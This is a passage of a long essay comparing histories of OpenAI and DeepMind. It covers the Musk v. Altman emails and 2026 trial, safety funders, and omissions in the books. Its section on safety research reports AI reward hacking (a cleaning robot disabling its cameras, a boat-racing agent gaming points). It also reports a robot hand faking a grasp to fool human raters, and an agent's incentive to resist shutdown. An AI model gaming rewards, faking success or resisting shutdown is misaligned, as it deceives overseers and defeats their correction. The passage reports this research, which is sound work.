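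Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In OpenAI's version, every reply is timestamped 2:17 p.m., so Altman appears to answer at once. The court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he replied the next morning.

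Accidents come up more directly in January 2018, after Musk wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" against Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." No other founder described the danger so bluntly in the published emails. He made the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was also thinking about how it could help OpenAI. He believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

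Musk left the board in February 2018. In April he approved OpenAI's charter, in which the laboratory promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that came close to AGI first. The founders do not discuss in these emails whether DeepMind would qualify.

### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland in the last week of April 2026, and testimony lasted about three weeks. The emails support Musk's testimony about Google's dominance far better than his claim that Page's insult led to OpenAI's founding.

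Some exhibits were awkward for Musk. In March 2023 he had written publicly that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, but his donations came to $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Within about two years of OpenAI's founding, he was also competing with his co-founders for talent. In June 2017, while he was funding OpenAI, he hired its researcher Andrej Karpathy for Tesla and joked that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". When he left the board, Zilis asked whether she should keep her distance from OpenAI. He told her to stay "close and friendly" while Tesla tried to hire three or four of its people, according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

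Altman came off badly for a different reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several witnesses called him dishonest. His own messages are more helpful on the founding. In an August 2018 email, he told Musk that he was considering taking no shares in OpenAI and was not doing it for the money. Fortune (2026) reported before the trial that in February 2023, a year before the lawsuit, Altman texted Musk that he did not think OpenAI "would have happened without you". Altman, Musk's main opponent, was trying to calm an angry man, but he still acknowledged that Musk's part was essential.

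The exhibits also show how attached Sutskever and Brockman remained to Musk. On New Year's Day 2018, three months after they warned him about dictatorship, Sutskever called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", and Brockman wrote that it was an honour to work with him. Zilis described Sutskever as "visibly devastated" when Musk left. They evidently distrusted what Musk might do with absolute power more than they disliked him.

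Entries from Brockman's diary came out before the trial, during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant papers. A diary may be better evidence of motive than an email, because its writer is not trying to persuade a donor or keep a colleague. But here too, lawyers chose which entries to use.

### The verdict

On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, 2026). Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, so Musk's claims had to concern harm from about 2021 or later. Several exhibits show that he knew about the changes at OpenAI before then. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

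Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a founding promise. The jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), so it did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. The verdict therefore does not prove either side's history of OpenAI.

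Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. DW reported that the judge had suggested an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

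### What the emails change in the earlier accounts

Metz, Isaacson and the Times reporters wrote before most of these documents became public. The emails confirm much of what their sources told them but contradict some of the best scenes in their accounts.

| Claim | Who made it | What the emails show |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Google drove the founding | Musk and others | Confirmed by Altman's first note |
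| Safety was part of the plan from the start | Brockman | Confirmed by the June 2015 plan |
| Many AI systems would keep one another in check | Isaacson | Confirmed by Brockman's answers to Wired in March 2016 |
| Musk founded the laboratory | Publisher's summary of *Genius Makers* | Corrected, since Altman proposed it |
| The quarrel with Page led to OpenAI | Musk | Corrected, since Musk had already agreed to the plan |
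| Musk and Altman named OpenAI at a dinner | Isaacson | Corrected by the emails of November 2015 |
| Musk wanted AI to be open like Linux | Musk, to Isaacson | True in part, but he accepted limits |
| Musk recruited Sutskever | Musk | Unsettled |
| What Page and Musk said to each other | Tegmark and others | Untouched |

This correction to Isaacson's account of OpenAI's name is new and fairly certain. He writes that Musk and Altman chose the name at a dinner, which Brockman dates to August 2015. On 20 November, Altman was still calling the project "YC AI", and two days later Brockman wrote that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names. Musk suggested "Freemind" that month, and Altman suggested "Axon". "OpenAI" appears in the drafts of 8 December. Someone may have mentioned it at the dinner, but the founders had clearly not settled on it then.

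The emails show Altman getting Sutskever's final promise and Musk offering to call anyone who was unsure. Musk may have made such calls earlier, but the emails wouldn't show them.

The published emails about the founding stop on 24 June 2015 and resume in October. The quarrel with Page, the Rosewood dinner and DeepMind's board meeting at SpaceX all took place in between, so readers still depend on people's memories of them. The founders may have mostly talked in person during those months, or the lawyers may have found no emails worth filing.

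The lawsuit was also about a charity's money and control, so the lawyers on both sides had little reason to file emails about technical safety work. The published emails barely mention OpenAI's safety team. One mention comes from January 2018, when Altman told Musk that some of the team's members had concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a new cryptocurrency. The team must have done other work, so the fact that few published emails discuss accidents is poor evidence that the founders seldom discussed them.

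Google and DeepMind were not defendants, and almost nothing in the collection comes from inside either company. Hassabis appears mainly as someone Musk, Sutskever and Brockman feared might become a dictator. In his only email among the exhibits, he warned that OpenAI's openness could be dangerous, and Sutskever largely agreed.

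## What the accounts leave out

The emails corrected scenes already in the books. The books cover other parts of the history briefly or not at all, and lawsuits have not produced documents about most of them.

All histories leave people out, as Craig S. Smith observed of *Genius Makers* in the Washington Post. Metz's appendix lists 61 "players", by the count of Mal Warwick on Books, a reader's review site, while the economists who used Census records followed 42,000 AI researchers. A critic could always name more missing people, but an omission matters only if including it would change the explanation of why something happened or why it happened when it did. The auction can be explained equally well without Hinton's tent of wet towels, but a history that omits Altman's email of May 2015 gives Musk too much credit for starting OpenAI.

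A book can also cover a subject briefly without omitting it, and people often confuse the two. Reviews can show that a book covers a subject, but a subject they don't mention may still be in it. Norman lists Schmidhuber and Deng among the characters in *Genius Makers*. The book also covers graphics chips, since one advance reader on NetGalley's *Member Reviews* most enjoyed the parts about which companies bought large numbers of them and which refused. The only fair complaint about these subjects is how much weight Metz gives them.

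The book's design affects that weight. In the table of contents, each of the 21 chapters has a quotation as its subtitle. A grant, a collection of photographs or a chip can't be quoted, so these are likely to appear as background in scenes about people.

### The safety organisations and their money

Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he decided it would probably be dangerous, and the institute turned to preventing disaster. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a book he co-wrote in 2025, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety, though it also describes MIRI as increasingly isolated.

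In the histories, Yudkowsky matters mainly for introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Transformer's review of the same book emphasises this introduction, arguing that Thiel's investment helped launch the race Yudkowsky had warned against. It quotes Altman's remark that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." But Altman was teasing an opponent, and nobody can know whether DeepMind would have found another investor. The introduction is ironic, but focusing on it gives a narrow idea of what the safety organisations did. They also gave prizes, wrote the arguments that the founders repeated, and later paid for research.

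Legg, for example, won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch in 2008 for his work on machine superintelligence. The prize was too small to shape a career, but it shows he had formal ties to the institute two years before DeepMind was founded.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, had better academic standing. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, traces the institute's funding to James Martin, who gave the university more than £70 million after Bostrom and others impressed him. According to the profile, only a small portion went to the institute. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there, the book that did most to bring the subject to wealthy people's attention.

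Documents from the time show that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influenced both of the men who announced OpenAI. On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reproduces the post. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Three months later he sent Musk his first note about a laboratory. A history that traces OpenAI to Musk's quarrel with Page leaves out the book, which both founders had publicly praised before the quarrel.

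The book also had critics who knew the subject well. Goertzel (2015), who had once employed Legg at an AI company, read Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation, and perhaps for restricting advanced work to a few government-approved researchers. This resembles the idea of a single careful group that Mallaby attributes to Hassabis, except that a government would choose the members. Goertzel was running an AI company, so he had reason to emphasize the most restrictive reading.

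Tegmark's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought the two worlds together. On *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about it, Tegmark recalls sending an invitation with two photographs, one of a man digging his car out of the snow and one of the beach by the hotel, and asking people where they would rather be. The episode presents the meeting as the birth of a camp of people who want advanced AI but also want to prepare for its dangers. This oversimplifies the history, since Legg had held roughly that view since at least 2008.

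The conference did have practical results. Attendees produced an open letter on research priorities, which thousands of people later signed, and Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced it would give about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom. Several others funded work on how machines could learn what people want by observing them.

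The announcement came one week after Musk agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory, so he was already paying for safety research at universities when he decided to back OpenAI. The grants show that he was willing to spend money on safety with no company to control and no race to win, which is better evidence of concern than his remarks at parties. But $10 million was a small part of his fortune, and he soon promised OpenAI far more.

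Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, explains the origins of Open Philanthropy, which made the largest early safety grant. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set up a foundation to give away most of their Facebook fortune. In 2011 it partnered with GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky had founded to find effective charities, and the partnership became Open Philanthropy. It followed the reasoning of effective altruism, which ranks causes by their scale, how easily money can help and how much others have neglected them. Preventing disaster from AI scored well because so few people were funding it.

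In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties on its grant page. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also explained that it made the grant mainly to gain a partnership and some influence over safety, rather than simply to fund research.

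| Date | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | James Martin, for the Future of Humanity Institute | A small part of more than £70 million |
| January 2015 | Musk, to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to 37 teams | About $7 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2014 to 2020 | Effective altruist funders, for AI safety | Under $50 million a year on average |
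| 2021 and 2022 | Effective altruist funders, for AI safety | Over $100 million each year |

The last two rows are estimates that Hao takes from Open Philanthropy's data and from a member of the effective altruism community. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the companies' spending. In 2019 alone, DeepMind spent £468 million on staff and related costs, more than ten times what these funders had been giving the whole field in an average year.

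The $30 million grant to OpenAI came close to the $38 million that Musk gave over the whole of his involvement. When he threatened in September 2017 to stop paying, OpenAI already had a second large donor, which cared chiefly about safety and had a seat on the board. OpenAI still needed Musk, because the grant's $10 million a year would not have bought the computers Sutskever wanted. But a history that goes straight from Musk's money to Microsoft's leaves out the donor with the clearest safety purpose. It also makes the later departure of Amodei and his colleagues look more sudden than it was.

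### What the safety researchers published

Metz knew about much of this. His 2018 article quotes Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute and describes a second conference held by Tegmark's institute, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. It also reports, in one sentence near the end, that both DeepMind and OpenAI had research groups working on AI safety. The article opens with Zuckerberg inviting Musk to dinner in November 2014 to talk him out of his fears, which makes a more dramatic scene than researchers writing a paper.

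The article also reports that at a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Among people working on AI, he said, the idea of worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument." This is the claim in the article that most needs to be read alongside the papers.

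By then Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set out five ways in which a learning machine could cause an accident, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because going round would take longer (side effects).
- It shuts off its own cameras, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess (reward hacking).
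- It cannot ask a person about every object it finds, so it has to work out from limited advice that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a telephone (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learns its job in an office and makes dangerous mistakes on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Etzioni could have accepted every item on this list without changing his mind, because none of them requires superintelligence. The six had written it that way so that researchers who disliked talk of extinction could work on the problems. But his division between worried philosophers and calm scientists was no longer accurate, because some of the worried people were now building the systems.

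OpenAI soon had an example of the second problem. Its researchers wanted a program to race well in a boat-racing game, but they rewarded it for points because points were easy to count. The program learned to score by spinning in circles and hitting the same targets, while crashing into walls and other boats, and it had no incentive to finish the race. Metz, who saw this at OpenAI for an August 2017 article, describes it in his 2018 article.

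Outside the companies, Nate Soares was the main author of much of MIRI's technical research, including *Corrigibility* (2015), according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He and his co-authors asked how to build a machine that would let people switch it off. A machine that pursues a goal normally has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. But if it is rewarded for being switched off, it may try to get someone to press the button. Soares and his co-authors examined several mathematical ways of making the machine indifferent to the button and found none that fully worked. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which addressed a narrower problem. It showed that some common learning methods would not learn to avoid interruptions, or needed only a small change to prevent this.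 The story of DeepMind's failed oversight board gives no reason to expect this collaboration with Bostrom's institute.

The paper with the largest consequences, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, replaced the score with human judgement. A program controls a simulated robot, for example, and at first moves it at random. Sometimes a person watches two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a number, so that the numbers for the preferred clip add up to more than those for the other. If the totals are A and B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The program then learns to earn as much predicted reward as possible, people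 compare new clips of its improved behaviour, and the reward model is updated. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a satisfactory score.

The program learned some Atari games about as well from comparisons as from the real score, but did clearly worse on others. OpenAI also reported a failure that mattered more for safety. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The people judging it rewarded what they saw, which shows that a method that depends on human approval can teach a machine to appear to perform well without doing so.

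Within five years OpenAI was using the same method to train chatbots. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank answers the program had written. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. Without this training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so the safety researchers' method is a large part of why ordinary people found ChatGPT useful.

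According to Hao, reinforcement learning from human feedback, code generation and the study of how models improve with size all began as safety projects at OpenAI, and many of the people worried about safety came to feel the company had co-opted their work. Other researchers had trained simpler programs from human feedback years earlier, so someone would probably have tried it on language models anyway. But at OpenAI the safety work on human feedback supplied the product, while the histories often describe safety and commerce as opposing sides, with one slowing the other down.

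"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," published in June 2017, included Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind among its authors. Three months later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk about their shared fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had first warned Hassabis about AI, was then publishing safety research with OpenAI's staff. Anyone who relies on the founders' emails will overestimate how much the two laboratories were at odds.

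### Reinforcement learning and the people who taught it

Reinforcement learning was decades old when DeepMind used it to teach a network to play Atari. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed its main ideas from the late 1970s and published the standard textbook in 1998. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM had combined it with a neural network in a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best people. Yet Norman finished *Genius Makers* under the impression that DeepMind had used "a new technique called reinforcement learning". One reader's mistake doesn't prove that Metz's book caused it, but a history centred on Hinton, whose field was neural networks, makes such mistakes more likely.

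This omission changes the explanation of DeepMind's rise. AlexNet could recognise images but could not choose actions, and DeepMind's Atari program had to do both. Sutton had moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 with provincial research funding, and he supervised Silver's doctorate there. Another Alberta group built the Arcade Learning Environment, software for testing programs on Atari games, which DeepMind used. In 2017 DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain in Edmonton, beside the university, with Sutton as one of its leaders. He and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

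"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning", the 2013 paper on the project that made DeepMind worth buying, had seven authors from several research traditions, and Hinton's students were a minority. Volodymyr Mnih had studied under Hinton, Kavukcuoglu under LeCun, Silver under Sutton, and Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra under Schmidhuber. Legg, who was not an author, had written his thesis under Hutter at the Swiss institute that Schmidhuber helped to direct.

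Schmidhuber has long complained that others get the credit for his work and that of earlier scientists. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) traces networks with many layers to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine in 1965, and the mathematics of backpropagation to the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. These claims matter for who deserves prizes, but they mostly don't help explain the talent race. Google bid for Hinton in 2012 because it wanted people who could make large networks work, not because it believed he had invented backpropagation.

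Some of Schmidhuber's work belongs in these accounts. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can retain information over a long sequence of words or sounds. Google used it for speech recognition and then for translation in the mid-2010s, and Sutskever used it in his best-known work at Google, a 2014 paper on translating between languages. The hiring contest in the books is easier to understand if they also explain Sutskever's work there, and the LSTM is as important to that explanation as AlexNet.

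Sociologists also explain the early setbacks of neural networks differently. One NetGalley reviewer concluded from Metz's book that Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, "single-handedly short-circuited a promising direction in AI research". Metz himself is more careful, and his first chapter describes Minsky as part of a larger backlash. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that Minsky and Seymour Papert's proofs about simple networks could be interpreted in more than one way. It says people read them as the end of the subject because a rival approach, which gave computers explicit rules and symbols, had by then secured its own institutions, money and authority. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters rewrote that history again. Minsky's quarrel with a former schoolmate is easier to remember than a change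 in who got grants, but it makes the long neglect of neural networks look like one man's fault.

### Chinese researchers as scientists

In the auction story, Yu is the man from Baidu who relays offers until an executive in Beijing takes over. Elsewhere in the book, China appears mainly as a competitor. The chapter "Hubris" has the subtitle "I knew when I gave the speech that the Chinese were coming", and the Kirkus review describes the contestants as a few giant companies and "one mega-nation".

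Yu was also an expert on the contest that Hinton's team had won. In 2010, when he worked for the Japanese company NEC, his group and a team from the University of Illinois won the first ImageNet challenge using older methods, with an error rate of about 28%. He therefore knew how hard it was to gain a few percentage points and how large an advance AlexNet's 16.4% was. This explains why he wrote to Hinton within days better than Baidu's wealth does. Deng, his companion on the flight to Beijing, had been working with Hinton on speech recognition at Microsoft since 2009, so he too had firsthand knowledge of the work he was judging.

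The most important later winner of the contest also came from China. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing won with ResNet, a network of up to 152 layers. Very deep networks had been hard to train because adding layers tended to make the results worse. The team gave every few layers a shortcut that passed their input along unchanged, so the layers only had to learn a correction to it. ResNet's error rate was 3.57%, less than a quarter of AlexNet's. Later versions of AlphaGo used the same kind of shortcut, and so does the transformer.

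ResNet doesn't fit easily into a story of an arms race between nations, because Chinese scientists invented it for an American company and published it openly. It also weakens the idea that only a handful of people in Toronto, Montreal and New York were skilled in deep learning. By 2015 that skill was spreading quickly, which fits the hiring studies better than the books.

### Labelled pictures, graphics chips and public money

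When Li began to build ImageNet, most researchers were trying to improve their programs, and few thought a larger collection of pictures would help. Everyone told her she was wrong and not to bother, according to Scientific American's *The Underappreciated Geniuses among Us*. Students would have needed decades to label millions of photographs, so her team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for short tasks. Li told a TED audience in 2015 that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had helped sort and label nearly a billion candidate images. Several people checked each picture, and the team asked for more opinions on difficult categories, such as a particular breed of cat.

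AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million of these pictures. Without the labels, Hinton's students would have had no contest to win and too little data to train such a large network. Paid workers supplied the labels behind the 2012 result, but readers of the books can come away with a different idea of where the data came from. The Los Angeles Times review of *Genius Makers* describes it as flowing in free of charge from users of Google and Facebook, which was true of much of what the companies did later.

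The workers who labeled ImageNet through Amazon Mechanical Turk probably earned very little, though no published figure covers them as a group. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) covers 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers and reports a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Three researchers in Toronto used ImageNet to produce the result on which they built a company, which they sold for $44 million.

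The contrast in pay is unfair but does not by itself pass the test, since the auction would have gone the same way if the labellers had earned more. The labellers' work does change the explanation, however. The books attribute the race to a shortage of talented people, and in 2012 there was one. But Hinton had been talented for decades. The change was that other people had paid for the labels and made the chips. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), a critical history of ImageNet, reaches the related conclusion that writing about the dataset tends to hide the workers' labour and treat their judgements as plain facts about the pictures.

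The books cover graphics chips more fully. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Ng showed at Stanford that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware, and gives neural networks as an example. Her argument helps explain the 26-year gap between the revival of backpropagation and AlexNet.

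The subject survived that gap because of public money. Metz's first chapter covers the early years well. After the Navy's support, Rosenblatt's laboratory won contracts from the Air Force and the Postal Service, which wanted to read addresses on envelopes. The field depended on governments in later decades too. Hinton left the United States in 1987 partly because he disliked relying on military money, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now known as CIFAR, helped bring him to Toronto. In 2004 it began a small programme on neural computation under his direction, which paid for LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others to meet regularly when few journals would accept their papers.

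Accounts that focus on stubborn individuals are incomplete. Hinton could keep working on an unpopular idea because he had a permanent university post and backing from a public body. Equally stubborn researchers who had neither presumably gave up. Canada funded the field again in 2017, when its government gave CIFAR C$125 million for a national AI strategy, partly to keep researchers from leaving.

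### Women in a small cast

Mal Warwick on Books names seven people as central to *Genius Makers*, all of them men. Wired and the Montreal company Element AI found that about 12% of the authors at three leading machine learning conferences in 2017 were women. Seven people drawn at random from such a field would all be men about 41% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that Metz overlooked anyone, especially since the reviewer, rather than Metz, chose the seven.

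The case for including Li is stronger because it does not depend on a quota. She created the dataset and the contest that settled the argument about neural networks, so she belongs among the central figures by the book's own standard, which is effect on the field. Her absence from the seven probably has as much to do with the kind of work she did as with her sex. She was not selling her expertise to a company in 2012, and she had made a collection of pictures rather than a program.

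### A book about people, published in 2021

Metz can defend many of these omissions. He set out to write about the people building AI, and said so. A reporter can interview Hinton for hours but not 50,000 anonymous workers, and most readers would not finish a book about grant programmes. He also published in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released. By then, training from human preferences had taught simulated robots to flip and helped language models summarise text. Few people expected it to help create one of the most widely used products in the world, so Metz was not careless to leave out a chapter on it. Anthropic had not yet announced itself, so Open Philanthropy's grant had fewer visible consequences.

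This answers the complaint about the 2017 paper, at least for *Genius Makers*. It also covers most of Schmidhuber's claims to priority and the small budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It works less well for the 2023 article, which appeared a year after ChatGPT and was about people who fear AI and build it anyway. Amodei fits that description exactly, because the method he had helped develop out of concern about accidents had just set off the boom the article describes. An article has little room, but this connection was close to its subject. Hao included it in her book about OpenAI, which had more space and came out two years later.

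Other omissions are harder to excuse because the facts were already plain in 2021 and bear on subjects the books cover. *Genius Makers* describes why large companies suddenly wanted a few neglected researchers. A full explanation would include ImageNet's paid labellers, whom Li had described to a large audience six years earlier, and the public money that kept those researchers at work. Any account of why Google wanted DeepMind also needs to cover reinforcement learning, and therefore Sutton and Alberta. Metz could have covered all of this by writing about people such as Sutton, Li and He, and Yu was already in the book.

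The safety organisations had tiny budgets and controlled no laboratory, so they can't replace the talent race as an explanation for how fast the companies moved. But Musk and Altman were both recommending Bostrom's book before they planned OpenAI, and in 2017 donors concerned about extinction put $30 million into OpenAI. A history that describes the founders' fear of AI should also cover where they had read about it and who else funded OpenAI.

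## How the accounts explain the founders' motives

The main histories report that the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI talked about the dangers of AI, and none treats that talk as a simple lie. They differ on whether the founders acted on their fear, found it useful, or lost sight of it under pressure from rivals and owners.

### Why the frightened people were also the builders

Metz and colleagues attribute the paradox to the founders' belief that "they alone" could keep AI from endangering the world. In a Wharton podcast interview, reported in *The People Behind the Machines*, Metz developed the argument, saying that this belief "gives them reason to race ahead" but that ambition, ego and a desire for influence lie beneath it. Readers can check the stated belief against what the founders wrote. Ambition is harder to detect, because a founder driven by either ambition or fear would have started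 a laboratory.

The order in which the laboratories appeared fits Metz's explanation. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told the political scientist Mounk that each began with the idea of being safer, as if in "a competitive safety thing". OpenAI's founders meant to be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Musk, who had voiced his fear of AI since 2012, later started his own company, xAI.

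But "they alone" is too strong for some of the founders. In his first note to Musk, Altman asked only that someone other than Google reach AGI first. OpenAI promised in its charter to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, and Legg had once wanted a parent organisation to fund several teams. The founders trusted themselves more than they trusted Page or one another, which is a weaker belief but enough to explain why they kept starting new laboratories.

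The founders' mix of excitement and alarm about AGI is also less paradoxical than it looks. In 2010 most researchers thought AGI was impossible or very distant, so they neither feared it nor tried to build it. Mallaby told Karabell, in *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, that DeepMind's founders looked for money at the Singularity Summit because nobody else believed in the idea. Anyone who believed in it had reason to be both excited and alarmed, so the fact that the same few people felt both does not show that one feeling caused the other.

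### Rivals or owners

Mallaby gives Hassabis the most credit of any founder. At an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely", and traced this to a fairly religious upbringing and a strong wish to treat people well. He supported this with a story that is evidence only of good manners. At a children's party, a friend, a publisher who had never written a line of code, told Hassabis how to improve his AI, and Hassabis said it was a very good idea.

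Hassabis's repeated attempts to put safeguards in place are better evidence. Besides the failed talks with Google, he suggested the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and he has long wanted an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A review in The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that he now hopes mainly to be present when people make the decisions. Mallaby thinks competition leaves Hassabis little choice, because a laboratory that holds back does not stop the others. He considered whether this makes Hassabis a hypocrite, but doubts that the world would be safer if Hassabis quit to become a physics professor.

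Olson also believes that the founders started with real ideals, but she puts more of the blame on the companies they came to depend on, Microsoft and Google. Owners and rivals can both push a founder towards speed and profit, but they would have affected DeepMind at different times. Olson's explanation implies that DeepMind's safeguards should have failed soon after its sale to Google in 2014, while Mallaby's implies that they should have lasted until a rival threatened DeepMind's lead.

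DeepMind's oversight board met only once, in 2015, and the negotiations known as Project Mario collapsed in 2019. Both efforts failed before DeepMind was seriously worried about OpenAI, which by Mallaby's own account happened only when ChatGPT appeared. He also told Mounk that Project Mario failed because a profit-making company could not accept outsiders having a say over its technology. His evidence on this point supports Olson's account.

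Mallaby's explanation works better for the period after 2022. In *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby*, published by Faster, Please!, he said that Hassabis had been free to choose projects such as predicting protein shapes, but that after ChatGPT every laboratory had to build a competitor. Hassabis told Mallaby at the time that "this is war". Google merged its two AI laboratories and rushed to release a chatbot.

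Hassabis had a reason to make a good impression on Mallaby. In asking for his cooperation, Mallaby argued that a man about to disrupt people's lives had better explain his motives, or the public would not accept the technology. The reviewers in The Wire think Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy". They note that Hassabis told Mallaby he had no interest in power for its own sake, yet quietly forced Suleyman out of the company. But Mallaby let Hassabis read the book without promising to change anything, and he kept a chapter Hassabis disliked about the attempts to leave Google.

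### Power and ambition

Hao is more sceptical about safety talk. In *Gods and Demons* she describes two camps in Silicon Valley, the "Doomers", who fear disaster, and the "Boomers", who want to develop AI as fast as possible. She argues that both camps think AGI is almost certain, and that each claims "a moral authority to keep AI development within the control of its adherents". On this reading, warnings about AI help to justify giving power to the people who issue them.

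Hao can make her argument even if everyone involved was sincere. She writes that Amodei took the risk of catastrophe very seriously and therefore found Altman's lack of openness alarming. Two of her chapter titles, "Divine Right" and "A Civilizing Mission", compare the laboratories to empires, and many people who served empires sincerely believed in their mission.

Her argument is hard to test, because a determined reader could see a bid for control in joining a laboratory, leaving it or asking for safeguards. A fair test is whether people worried about AI gave up power when they had the chance. The results are mixed. Sutskever and Brockman opposed letting any one person control AGI, but they would have shared the power they denied to Musk. Hassabis's international body would restrict Google, but strict rules can also protect a leading company from newcomers.

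Hagey's biography explains Altman's motives mainly through his character. She portrays him as a gifted deal-maker who likes risk, has an almost religious faith in technological progress, and sometimes moves too fast for the people around him. If she is right, AGI would have attracted him because it was the largest project available, whatever he thought of its dangers. Sutskever and Brockman raised a similar doubt in 2017 when they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. His 2015 blog post about superhuman AI is some evidence that he also took the danger seriously, although he proposed a laboratory soon afterwards.

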